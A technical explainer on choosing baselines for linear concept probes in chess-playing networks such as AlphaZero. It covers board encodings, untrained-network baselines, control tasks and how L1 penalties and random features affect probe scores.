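# Baselines for concept probes in game-playing networks: the board encoding, untrained networks and control tasks

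## What a concept probe measures and what its score leaves open

A concept probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from the internal activations of a neural network. In work on game-playing networks, the concept is a property of the position, such as the material balance in chess or whether the side to move is in check. Probes are one of the main tools for finding out what a network computes after it has learned a game by playing against itself. If a simple probe can predict "in check" from the activations, they contain information about check, but the network may not have learned to represent it.

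A high probe score alone does not show that the network has learned the concept. For example, the input position already determines whether the king is in check, before the network computes anything. Probes can also score well on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and a probe with enough training data may learn to compute the concept itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method in language processing, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that number is high or low. Answering requires a baseline for comparison, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing that baseline.

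### The network

The running example is AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi through self-play. It combines a neural network with a tree search that repeatedly runs the network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed the chess network without the search, testing for a wide range of human concepts at every layer and at many points during training.

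The board encoding is the network's input, a stack of 8×8 planes with one number per square. Twelve planes mark the pieces, one for each of the six types on each side, with a 1 where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before. AlphaZero stacks these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, then adds seven planes for the side to move, the four castling rights and two move counters. That makes 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 planes, or 7,616 numbers. The encoding always shows the board from the point of view of the side to move.

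Twenty blocks of computation follow. Each block takes the output of the block before it, adds the result of two small convolutions (operations that combine each square's values with those of its neighbours), and sets negative values to zero. The output of a block, which McGrath and colleagues call a layer, has 256 numbers for each square, or 8×8×256 = 16,384 activations in total, more than twice as many as the board encoding has. After the last block, the network splits into two "heads". The policy head gives a probability for each possible move, and the value head predicts the outcome of the game.

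### Concepts and probes

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns each position a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values. Many of their concepts are engine-defined, meaning that the code of a chess engine computes the value. They used Stockfish 8, whose handcrafted evaluation adds up separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on. The value of "threats" in a middlegame position, for instance, is Stockfish's threat score for White minus its threat score for Black. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and contested files.

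Defining concepts by code makes labels exact and easy to produce, which is rarely possible when probing language models. But it also builds the programmers' judgments into the labels. Stockfish's threat score depends both on which threats exist and on how much its programmers thought each one was worth. If a probe predicts the score badly, the network may not represent the threats, or it may weight them differently.

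Write z for the activations of one layer on one position. For a continuous concept the probe is a weighted sum,

g(z) = w·z + b,

with one weight per activation and a constant b. For a binary concept the probe passes the same sum through a logistic function,

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

which turns it into a number between 0 and 1; the probe predicts "yes" above one half. Training chooses w and b to make the squared difference between g(z) and the true concept value small, with an added penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. A concept that such a probe predicts well on new positions is linearly decodable from that layer.

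McGrath and colleagues took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, computed the concepts and activations for every position, and removed duplicates by comparing FEN strings (the standard one-line text record of a chess position). Otherwise, positions from common openings would appear in both the training and test data, and a probe could score well on them by memorization. For each continuous concept, they then sampled 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing. For binary concepts, they also made the number of positive and negative examples equal in each set. Check is rare, so a probe that always predicted "no" would look accurate on unbalanced data. Balancing left less data for concepts with few positive examples, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

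McGrath and colleagues sampled positions rather than whole games, so two positions a move apart in the same game can fall on opposite sides of the split. This leak between training and test data is probably small for continuous concepts, since 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games is about one per game. It could be larger for rare binary concepts, where balancing the classes uses a much bigger share of the available positive examples. However the positions are split, if the network tracks some other property that nearly always accompanies the concept, a probe can read that property instead and do just as well on new positions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell such a confounder from the concept itself.

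### The two scores

For continuous concepts McGrath and colleagues report the coefficient of determination on the test positions,

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value of the concept at a position, g the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value over the test set. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that ignores the position and always predicts the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. For Stockfish's total evaluation they found an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards. The probe's squared error was, in other words, less than a quarter of what constant guessing would give.

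For binary concepts they rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0:

s = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Some researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8. Others leave accuracy as it is. Pálsson and Björnsson do so in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, a study of the network inside a later version of Stockfish, so guessing scores 0.5 in their results.

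The rescaling does not seem to make binary and continuous concepts directly comparable, although McGrath and colleagues say it does. The two scales match at 0 and 1 but differ in between. For example, a probe that answers correctly 90% of the time on a balanced yes/no concept has a rescaled accuracy of 0.8. Scoring the same answers with r² gives 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, because the mean squared error is 0.1 and the variance of the labels is 0.25. It is therefore safe to compare scores for one concept across layers or networks, but not to rank a binary concept above a continuous one because the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

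No particular score marks the point at which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues say this too, and they put more weight on sharp rises between layers or training stages than on any single score.

### Why "the network contains the information" is not enough

One might hope to do without comparisons by asking how much information about the concept a layer contains. Information theory has a standard measure for this, mutual information, written I(C; Z): the average reduction in uncertainty about C that comes from knowing Z. It also has a theorem, the data processing inequality, which makes the measure nearly useless for the purpose. Call the board encoding Z⁰ and the activations at layer l Zˡ. The network computes Zˡ from Z⁰ and nothing else, so

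I(C; Zˡ) ≤ I(C; Z⁰).

In plain words, a network cannot add information about the position. It can only preserve what the input holds or lose some of it.

In games, an engine-defined concept is a function of the position, so knowing the board leaves no uncertainty about the concept. The mutual information I(C; Z⁰) between the concept and the board encoding is therefore already as large as it can be. A trained layer can at most equal it, and a layer with random weights does equal it if it never maps two positions with different concept values to the same activations.

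In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that a language model's activations hold no more information about grammar than the original sentence does. They also concluded, though many users of probes resist this, that if the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is always the most accurate one, however complex, and there is no difference between a representation that encodes a concept and a probe that learns it. In chess, the ideal probe by this standard would reconstruct the board from the activations and then run Stockfish's code on it. It would score 1 on the raw input and on any network, trained or not, that had kept the board intact. These scores would be correct estimates of information, but they could not distinguish a grandmaster-level network from a random one.

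A network can change how easily the information in its input can be extracted. McGrath and colleagues compare an image with an encrypted copy, which has the same content but is of no use to a viewer. Alain and Bengio (2016) had already argued in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that networks distil representations that are useful for further computation, and that information content in the technical sense is irrelevant.

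McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) express this idea formally in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the AlphaZero study. They use predictive V-information, which measures the information available to an observer who can apply only a restricted set of functions. If those functions are linear, it is proportional to the r² of the best linear predictor. Unlike mutual information, predictive V-information can grow from one layer to the next.

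"The concept is encoded at layer 10" has to mean that a probe of a given kind extracts the concept more accurately from layer 10 than from something else. Strictly, an accuracy of 0.5 implies only that this kind of probe found no information about the concept in a layer, although Pálsson and Björnsson write that it implies the layer has none.

### Four sources of a high score

The right baseline for a probe's score depends on which explanation of the score one wants to exclude. Four things can raise the score, and what the network learned is only one of them.

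| Source of the score | Comparison that isolates it | What the comparison changes |
|---|---|---|
| The board encoding | Input-layer baseline | The same kind of probe reads the board encoding instead of activations |
| The architecture with random weights | Untrained-network baseline | The same kind of probe reads the same layer of a network with random weights |
| The probe's own learning | Control task | The probe faces altered labels or inputs, so that the structure under study cannot help it |
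| Training | Gain over the untrained-network baseline | Subtract the untrained network's score from the trained network's score at the same layer |

Researchers compared probes on trained and untrained networks before they used this baseline for games. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes, ran them on an untrained image network as well as on trained ones. *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) and *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) then used untrained networks as baselines in studies of sentence representations.

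The results of Conneau and colleagues show how much a comparison can alter the reading of a score. One of their tasks was to decide whether someone had replaced a word in a sentence with an unsuitable one, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on a network trained to translate English into French reached 73.2%, which looks like evidence that translation teaches a network something about meaning. The same architecture with random weights reached 73.3%. An average of the word vectors at the input, with no network at all, reached only 54.2%, so nearly all of the improvement over guessing came from the architecture. For the tense of the main verb the input did the work: 89.1% from averaged word vectors, 89.2% from the untrained network and 89.5% from the trained one. Training did matter when the task was to detect that two clauses had changed places, with 54.8%, 68.3% and 75.4% in the same order.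 (The word vectors were themselves the product of earlier training, so even the "untrained" network had some learning behind it. The zeros and ones of a chess encoding have none.)

In practice, the sources of a probe's score overlap. A probe learns from its training data whatever input it receives, so the input-layer and untrained-network baselines both already include the probe's own contribution. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments on two tasks that involve labelling words by grammatical role, the untrained network came within 3 and 8 percentage points of the best trained one. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network fell behind every trained network, and even behind the crude rule of giving each word its most frequent label. They argue that random weights preserve the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with plenty of data memorises which combinations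 of words go with which label. To support this, they showed that probes could recover neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. The apparent contribution of the random weights was therefore largely the probe's own learning from a well-preserved input.

In their AlphaZero study, McGrath and colleagues plot a grid of scores for each concept, with network depth on one axis and training time on the other. Two edges of the grid are baselines, since depth 0 is the board encoding and training step 0 is the network with random weights. A separate control with random labels scores zero everywhere. For many concepts, the scores are low along both edges and rise only inside the grid, as expected if training made the concept easier to extract. For others, including piece counts, the score is already high at depth 0.

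## Reading concepts directly from the board encoding

For many concepts, one can work out on paper how well a linear probe could do at depth 0, before training anything. Material is the simplest case. Chess players count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and McGrath and colleagues use the same values for one of their own concepts. Let P, N, B, R and Q be the sums of the 64 numbers in the planes for the mover's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and P′, N′, B′, R′ and Q′ the same sums for the opponent. Each sum is the number of those pieces on the board. The material difference is

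M = (P + 3N + 3B + 5R + 9Q) − (P′ + 3N′ + 3B′ + 5R′ + 9Q′).

Material balance in chess is a weighted sum of the input numbers, which is the kind of sum a linear probe computes. The weight is 9 on every square of the mover's queen plane, −9 on every square of the opponent's, and so on for the other pieces.

In a position with White to move, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on f3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, bishops on d6 and e6, and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The mover's planes contribute 11 points: 5 for the rook, 3 for the knight and 3 for the pawns. The opponent's planes subtract 10: 6 for the bishops and 4 for the pawns. The result is 1, so White is ahead by the value of one pawn. A probe with these weights predicts material balance with an r² of 1 on any set of positions, without using a network.

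### Which concepts a weighted sum can reach

Other concepts differ in how much of them a weighted sum can express. The table sorts some common ones for AlphaZero's piece planes.

| Concept | How it depends on the board | Best linear probe on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Piece counts, material, piece-square scores | A sum over single squares | Exact |
| Has a queen, is ahead in material | Whether such a sum passes a threshold | Exact, with a logistic probe |
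| In check, has a pinned piece, has a passed pawn | Which pieces stand on which squares together | Inexact, often better than guessing |
| Mobility | A count of moves, many of which other pieces block | Inexact, often well above zero |

A piece-square score gives each piece a value that depends on where it stands, for example more for a knight in the centre than for one in the corner. The probe has a separate weight for every square of every plane, so it can compute this score as easily as material. To detect a queen, the probe adds up the mover's queen plane, subtracts one half and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. It can detect the bishop pair in much the same way, with a threshold of two bishops, and fails only in the rare game where a player promotes a pawn to a second bishop on the same colour. No threshold on a weighted sum can detect opposite-coloured bishops, where each side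 has one bishop and the two stand on different colours.

Check is also out of reach, and a small example proves it. Put a white king on a8 or b8, a black rook on a1 or b1 and the black king on h4, with White to move and the history planes blank. White is in check when the white king and the rook share a file. Write f(K, R) for the probe's weighted sum with the white king on K and the rook on R. Each piece adds a fixed amount to the sum, wherever the other piece stands, so

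f(a8, a1) + f(b8, b1) = f(a8, b1) + f(b8, a1).

Both positions on the left are checks, so both sums must lie above the probe's threshold. Neither position on the right is a check, so both of those sums must lie below it. The two sides therefore cannot be equal, so no choice of weights classifies all four positions correctly. The same argument works for passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn ahead of them on their own file or the files beside it. If a white pawn is on a5 or h5 and a black pawn is on a7 or h7, the white pawn is passed only when the two are on different files.

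A linear probe can still read some concepts that depend on several squares at once. Whether White has a passed pawn on e5 depends on seven squares, and a linear probe gets it right every time. It adds 1 for a white pawn on e5, subtracts 1 for each black pawn on d6, d7, e6, e7, f6 or f7, and answers "yes" if the total is above one half. The probe has trouble when the same weights have to work for pawns on every square. A concept with a simple definition can therefore have a poor input-layer baseline, even though a linear probe on the same input can reproduce a large table of piece-square values perfectly.

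Probes often do better than guessing on concepts they cannot compute, because those concepts correlate with something simpler. One concept used by McGrath and colleagues is whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen, which requires the opponent to have one. Suppose that 60% of the positions where no such capture is possible also contain an enemy queen. On a balanced test set, a probe that predicts "yes" whenever there is an enemy queen would classify all the positives and 40% of the negatives correctly. Its accuracy would be 70%, or 0.4 on the rescaled measure, without using any information about attacks.

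A weighted sum of the board inputs can also approximate mobility. A knight has two moves from a corner and up to eight from the centre, and a player with a queen usually has more moves than a player without one. The sum captures both effects and misses only the effect of pieces blocking lines. The stage of the game also helps predict many concepts, and it can be estimated from either the piece counts or AlphaZero's move counter.

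Some engine-defined concepts are nearly linear in the board encoding. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess network using concepts from Stockfish 8, describes the engine's material score as a sum of piece values that change with the phase of the game. With only middlegame or only endgame values, the score would be a weighted sum of the pieces, which a linear probe could match exactly. But the engine blends the two sets of values according to how many pieces remain, which multiplies one sum over the pieces by another. A linear probe can't match that product exactly, though it should come close.

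### Why the material difference looked unreadable

The results at depth 0 do not always match these derivations. McGrath and colleagues could predict the piece count for either side at every layer, including the input, and at every stage of training, but they could predict the material difference only after training. This is odd because the difference is also linear in the input, and subtracting the probe weights for one count from those for the other gives a probe that predicts it.

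McGrath and colleagues attribute the result to the sparsity of their probes. Their training objective adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the squared error, with λ set to 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01. The board encoding spreads material over many small numbers, and each of them needs its own weight. Knights, bishops, rooks and queens can stand on 64 squares and pawns on 48, so the exact weights for one side's material have an absolute sum of

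48 × 1 + 64 × (3 + 3 + 5 + 9) = 1,328.

The sum for the difference is twice that, 2,656. The penalty at the smallest λ is therefore about 3.98 for one side's material and 7.97 for the difference.

A probe with no weights always predicts the average, so its mean squared error is the variance of the concept, and that is the most error the weights can remove. Suppose that one side's material has a standard deviation of 8 points, and so a variance of 64. The exact weights remove an error of 64 and add a penalty of only 3.98. The difference in material between the two sides varies much less, because captures tend to come in exchanges and the two totals fall together. If its standard deviation is 2 points, its variance is 4, and the exact weights add a penalty of 7.97 to remove an error of 4, so the probe does better with no weights.

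A probe can also shrink its weights instead of dropping them. If it multiplies all the exact weights by a factor a, and V is the variance and L the absolute sum, its total loss is

(1 − a)²V + aλL,

which is smallest at a = 1 − λL/(2V), or at zero if that is negative. For one side's material this gives a = 0.97 and an r² of 0.999. For the difference it gives a = 0.004 and an r² of about 0.01. The same probe, on the same input, would find one concept nearly perfectly and the other hardly at all, although both are exactly linear.

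These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not reconstruct the actual scores. The standard deviations are assumed, and the result for the difference is sensitive to them. A standard deviation of 3 points instead of 2 would give an r² of about 0.80 at the smallest λ and zero at the largest. A real probe can also do better than uniform shrinking by keeping weights on the squares where pieces most often stand. The calculation assumes that the squared error is averaged over positions. If it were summed over 100,000 positions, the penalty would have little effect.

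The scale of the concept could matter too. McGrath and colleagues mention no rescaling of the concepts for their probes, and divide Stockfish's terms by their standard deviations only in a separate regression that predicts AlphaZero's own evaluation. But rescaling would not remove the problem. If both concepts were scaled to a variance of 1, the weights could reduce the mean squared error by at most 1. The penalty on the exact weights would be 3.98/8 = 0.50 for one side's material and 7.97/2 = 3.98 for the difference, so the reduction in error would exceed the penalty only for one side's material.

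One side's material may have been easier to predict than the material difference for a second reason. It falls as the game goes on, so a single weight on the move counter already predicts part of it. The difference has no comparably simple predictor.

Training, then, probably reduced the penalty on the weights needed to read out the concept. If a trained layer had one activation equal to the material difference, the probe would need a single weight of 1, and the penalty would be 0.003 instead of 7.97. A larger activation would need an even smaller weight. Gathering a sum from 608 squares into a few activations is a real change in the network, and a plausible one for a network that has to evaluate positions. But the low score at depth 0 does not show that a linear function of the board could not compute the concept.

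This qualifies a claim in the published version of the study, where McGrath and colleagues take low scores at the input and at initialization as a sign that their plots measure changes in computation rather than concepts that were already predictable from the input. The four-position example supports this inference for check, but the inference fails for the material difference because the weights that predict it perfectly from the input are known in advance.

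An input-layer baseline therefore depends on the penalty used to fit the probe. A score of zero can mean either that no weights predict the concept well or that the penalty kept the probe from using the weights that do. Refitting the input probe without the penalty would distinguish these cases. With 100,000 positions and 7,616 inputs, there are about 13 positions per weight, and engine-defined concepts contain no noise, so ordinary least squares should recover material almost exactly. Researchers also disagree more broadly about how large or flexible a probe should be.

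### How the encoding changes the baseline

Researchers often speak of "the input" as if every chess network received the same one. The choice of encoding can change the baseline even when it adds no information about the position. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network with 52 input planes, among them masks that mark all the pieces of a side regardless of type. Give such a mask a weight of 3 on every square. Knights and bishops then need no weights of their own, pawns need −2, rooks 2 and queens 6, while the constant in the probe removes the 3 points that the mask gives the king. The absolute sum for one side's material falls from 1,328 to

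64 × (3 + 2 + 6) + 48 × 2 = 800.

For the difference, it falls to 1,600. With the same assumed variance and the smallest λ, the r² for the difference rises from 0.01 to 0.64, even though the masks can be computed from the other planes.

Other encodings include the concept itself. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) adds planes for the material difference, for opposite-coloured bishops and for the pieces that are giving check. The material planes give a separate difference for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, so a linear probe needs only five weights to read the total. It can detect "in check" by applying a threshold to the sum of the plane that marks checking pieces. The paper adds these planes so that the network doesn't have to compute the features, and it reports clear improvements in how well the network predicts moves and outcomes. A probe for check on this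 network would score perfectly at every layer that preserved the plane. The same score on AlphaZero would be much stronger evidence that the network had learned to compute check, because AlphaZero's input has no such plane.

The history included in the input also affects what a linear probe can read from it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the original description of AlphaZero, specifies eight complete board positions in the input. The number of pieces captured over the last few moves is therefore a linear function of the input, since it equals the earlier piece count minus the current one. For history, the network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* receives only the origin and destination squares of the last eight moves by either side. A probe can use these to read where the last piece landed, but the number of captures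 is not a simple difference between planes.

A baseline can fail because the encoding and the concept use different points of view. In the worked position above, White is a pawn ahead. Suppose it is Black's turn instead. In an encoding from the mover's side, the two sets of planes change places and the weighted sum gives −1, but White minus Black is still +1. To correct this, the probe would have to multiply the sum by −1 whenever Black is to move, but a weighted sum cannot multiply one input by another. AlphaZero's colour plane only lets it add a constant that depends on whose turn it is. The encoding in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* has no colour plane, so a position and its colour-reversed mirror image produce the same input, and no probe of any kind could determine the sign. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* avoids the mismatch by converting Stockfish's White and Black terms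 into "mine" and "opponent" and reversing signs when Black is to move. Without such a conversion, a baseline near zero might reflect only the difference in point of view.

Stockfish has used a small neural network called NNUE since version 12. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network's yes-or-no inputs describe where the pieces stand in relation to a king. Each input stands for a combination such as "king on g1 and enemy knight on f3". According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the version in Stockfish 14 has 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 of these inputs for each side.

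This makes some concepts much easier to read. The king and rook example no longer rules out a linear probe, because "king on a8, rook on a1" and "king on b8, rook on b1" are now separate inputs with separate weights. A linear probe can detect knight and pawn checks exactly, because nothing can block them and the probe can add up the combinations in which such a piece attacks the king. Checks by rooks, bishops and queens still depend on the squares in between. Material is still linear but becomes harder to learn, because the probe needs a separate copy of the piece values for each of the 64 king squares. Under an L1 penalty, it would probably learn them only for squares where kings often stand. An input-layer baseline for check or material in NNUE therefore can't be used to predict the one for AlphaZero.

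Some text encodings lay out the board almost square by square, while others don't include the board at all. FEN lists the pieces rank by rank and shortens each run of empty squares to a digit, so the same square can appear at different places in the string. The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) receive a modified version that writes every empty square as a dot, so the board always takes up 64 characters and each character belongs to a fixed square. If a probe receives these characters as zeros and ones, with one number for each possible symbol at each place, it has the same information as the piece planes and can read material just as easily. But the letters distinguish White from Black, not the mover from the opponent. A linear probe can therefore read White's material minus Black's but not the mover's material advantage, which is the reverse of what it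 can read from AlphaZero's encoding.

Some networks receive only the moves of the game. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) argues that a linear probe is strong evidence in this case, because the board is not a linear function of the moves. One has to follow the pieces through the game to know what stands on e5. The same argument applies to the Othello network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which also receives only moves.

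The contents of individual squares are harder to read from a list of moves than from a board encoding, but some other concepts are easier. Standard chess notation marks each capture with an "x", so the total number of pieces is 32 minus the number of x's, which is a linear function of the text. It also puts a plus sign after a checking move, so a network that receives this text can read "in check" from the end of the last move, while AlphaZero has to combine information from squares across the board. Notation that gives only the origin and destination squares removes both shortcuts.

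### High accuracy in early layers without an input baseline

A recent study shows how much the missing comparison can matter. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a 270-million-parameter network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that plays at grandmaster level without search. The study tested six strategic concepts, including knight outposts, control of the centre and the advance of the pawns on the a-, b- and c-files. The labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts chose to illustrate such themes.

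Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of an 18-layer chess network. In layers 2 and 5, their best method reached about 80–85% accuracy for most concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as humans do and that deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

They report no probes on the board encoding or an untrained network, and no control task. They describe the early layers as close to the raw board encoding, and the layers nearest the input have the highest scores. The high scores may therefore reflect information already in the encoding. Knight outposts and advanced pawns depend partly on which piece stands on which square, so a weighted sum over the input could predict them well. In AlphaZero, by contrast, McGrath and colleagues found that scores for many concepts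 were low at the input and rose over roughly the first ten layers.

A linear probe on the 64 board characters would test this. If it also reached 80–85%, the early layers would have added nothing that such a probe could detect, and the decline would show only that board details become harder to extract as the network computes its output. The claim about early layers would be far stronger if the probe reached 60%, because the first two layers would then have made the concepts much easier to read. With 13 possible symbols for each of the 64 squares, the probe would have 832 inputs, close enough to the 1,024 activations used by the two linear methods for a fair comparison. But with at most 1,500 positions, the results of both probes would depend heavily on their penalties, which would need to be tuned separately.

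The baseline probe would also need the entire input. Two of the three methods read activations at only one of the 79 places in the sequence, where the network produces its output. Before the first layer, that place holds no information about the board, so a probe there would score 50%. A rise to 80% at layer 2 might then mean only that the network had copied board information to that place.

Lomasov and colleagues append the network's chosen move to the input position and record the resulting activations. Two of their concepts are the advance of the a-, b- and c-pawns and the advance of the f-, g- and h-pawns. If the chosen move is b4–b5, the move alone is a strong clue to the label. A useful baseline would therefore test the board alone, the move alone and both together.

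The highest accuracy, 85.68%, may not be comparable with ordinary classification accuracy. It comes from a method that looks for a direction along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it, and its training compares positions in pairs. If the reported accuracy is also the share of pairs in the right order, it will be higher than ordinary accuracy for the same separation between the two groups. For example, if the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, 77% accuracy on single positions corresponds to about 85% on pairs. Logistic regression, which classifies positions one at a time, reached 71–82% on the six concepts.

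The third method reads all 79 places but scored only 57–67%. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that the organisation of information across the full sequence becomes increasingly alien. A simpler reason may be that the probe gives each place a single weight, applied to all 1,024 activations there. On the raw characters, such a probe could count pieces and compute material, but it could not value a knight on e5 differently from a pawn on e5 without doing the same on every other square. An input baseline with the same probe would show how much of the low score comes from this restriction.

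Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game. They selected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, labeled by expert players. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions. They describe the drop as 10–20%, although the drops in their table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and take it as evidence that the network relies on memorized patterns. A probe on the board encoding would probably lose accuracy too, because pieces stand on different squares in Chess960 and different people chose the positions. If it lost as much as the probes on the network, the drop would not be evidence that the network had memorized anything.

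## Why a network with random weights already carries concepts

A linear probe on the board encoding cannot detect check exactly, because a weighted sum cannot depend on the king's position relative to the rook. The same kind of probe can do better on an untrained network, because the random weights keep most of the input, spread it over more numbers, and combine the contents of different squares in ways that the encoding does not.

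### What random weights do to the board

AlphaZero's first layer slides 256 filters across the board. Each filter takes a weighted sum of all 119 planes over a 3×3 window, using 9 × 119 = 1,071 weights. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose the weights are drawn at random, symmetrically around zero, and a bishop replaces a knight on e5. Nine windows contain e5, so the swap alters 9 × 256 = 2,304 sums. An activation stays the same only if its sum is negative both before and after the swap. The chance of that is at most one half, so on average at least 1,152 activations change. Two different positions will practically never produce the same activations, so the random layer has lost no information about the board.

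Random filters also keep much of that information linearly decodable. If every filter were paired with its negative, a probe could recover the original sum s exactly, since ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s. Random filters do not come in exact pairs, but there are more than two activations for every input number, so a probe can approximate many of the original sums. Pálsson and Björnsson similarly argue that after a single linear layer in Stockfish's network, a probe only has to undo that layer's weights to recover the input, so they probe the second layer instead.

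Skip connections carry the information into deeper layers, because each block adds the result of its convolutions to the activations it receives instead of replacing them. In an untrained network the addition is random, and it erases a copied value only where it is negative and larger in magnitude than that value. AlphaZero also caps activations at 15, which would lose further detail if the random additions piled up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measured this kind of loss in Pythia-160m, a small language model that also has skip connections. A linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the learned word embeddings with an r² of about 0.45. The r² was still about 0.38 after the embeddings passed through all the model's blocks, whose weights had been randomized.

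The first layer also widens the representation, from 7,616 inputs to 16,384 activations. The extra activations help a linear probe only because of the ReLU, which makes each one nonzero for some positions and zero for others, depending on several squares at once. Without the ReLU, every activation would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and a linear probe on them could compute only what a probe on the inputs already can.

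*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case where probes on an untrained network scored well above the raw input. It used EEG data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On one set of recordings, the reference score for the raw signal was near 0.5, the score for guessing. Probes on three randomly initialised copies of REVE, a network for EEG data, averaged 0.691, and a probe on the trained network reached 0.793. About two thirds of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the architecture and the probe, without training the network.

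### A concept that needs a non-linear unit

Opposite-coloured bishops show how a random unit can help. Consider positions where each side has exactly one bishop. Let a be 1 if the mover's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and define b the same way for the opponent's bishop. Each is a weighted sum of the board encoding, because a probe can compute it by adding the 32 light-square entries in that side's bishop plane. The concept c is the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

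| a | b | c | a + b | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally common, a on its own says nothing about c, since c is 1 in half of the positions with a = 1 and in half of those with a = 0. The same holds for b. The best linear prediction from a and b is then the constant 1/2, with an r² of 0. One non-linear unit is enough to fix this:

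c = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1).

The unit switches on only when both bishops stand on light squares, and subtracting it twice corrects the last row of the table.

The probe does not need this particular unit. Take one with arbitrary weights, h = ReLU(0.5a − b + 0.5). Its values in the four rows are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and

c = 4h − a + 3b − 2

is also exact. Almost any unit works as long as its sum is positive in some of the four cases and negative in others. If units have no constant term, half of all random ones qualify, namely those whose weights for a and b have opposite signs. In real games a and b are unlikely to be perfectly balanced and independent, so the input-layer baseline for this concept would probably be somewhat above zero.

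No unit in a random network receives a and b directly. Each unit gives each bishop a different random weight on each square, so it may help the probe with some placements of the bishops and hurt it with others. The other pieces also shift the unit's sum. The probe therefore has to combine many units. In 2007 and 2008, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht studied how well this works, and their work started random-feature theory.

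Suppose that the concept's value at a position x is the average of β·h(x) over all the units that a random draw could produce. Here h(x) is a unit's output, between 0 and 1, and β is a multiplier that depends on the unit and never exceeds C in size. Averaging β·h(x) over N randomly drawn units then gives an unbiased estimate of the concept's value, with a variance of at most C²/N. With enough training data, the probe can find multipliers at least as good as these, so its mean squared error should also be at most C²/N.

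Doubling the number of units halves this bound, but C can be enormous. C is small when typical random units already resemble parts of the concept, and large when the concept depends on units that a random draw almost never produces, such as one that switches on only if a rook and a king share a file and every square between them is empty. Random weights should therefore help more with simple pairs of pieces than with pins or long-range checks.

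### How far a random unit can reach

Convolutions restrict which pieces a unit can combine. A first-layer activation depends only on its own square and the squares next to it. Each residual block has two 3×3 convolutions, so it extends this reach by two squares. An activation at a1 can therefore depend on a8, seven squares away, only after the first layer and three residual blocks, since 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7.

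Units in the middle of the board can combine distant pieces in earlier layers, and the probe only needs some unit that receives both pieces. Two bishops can stand on 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs of squares. In the first layer, some unit receives both bishops for 1,092 of these pairs (27%). This rises to 3,780 pairs (94%) after one block and to all of them after two, when a unit on d4 covers the whole board. If the bishops stood on random squares and the other pieces carried no information about them, a linear probe on the first layer could reach an r² of only about 0.27 for opposite-coloured bishops, however many random filters the layer had.

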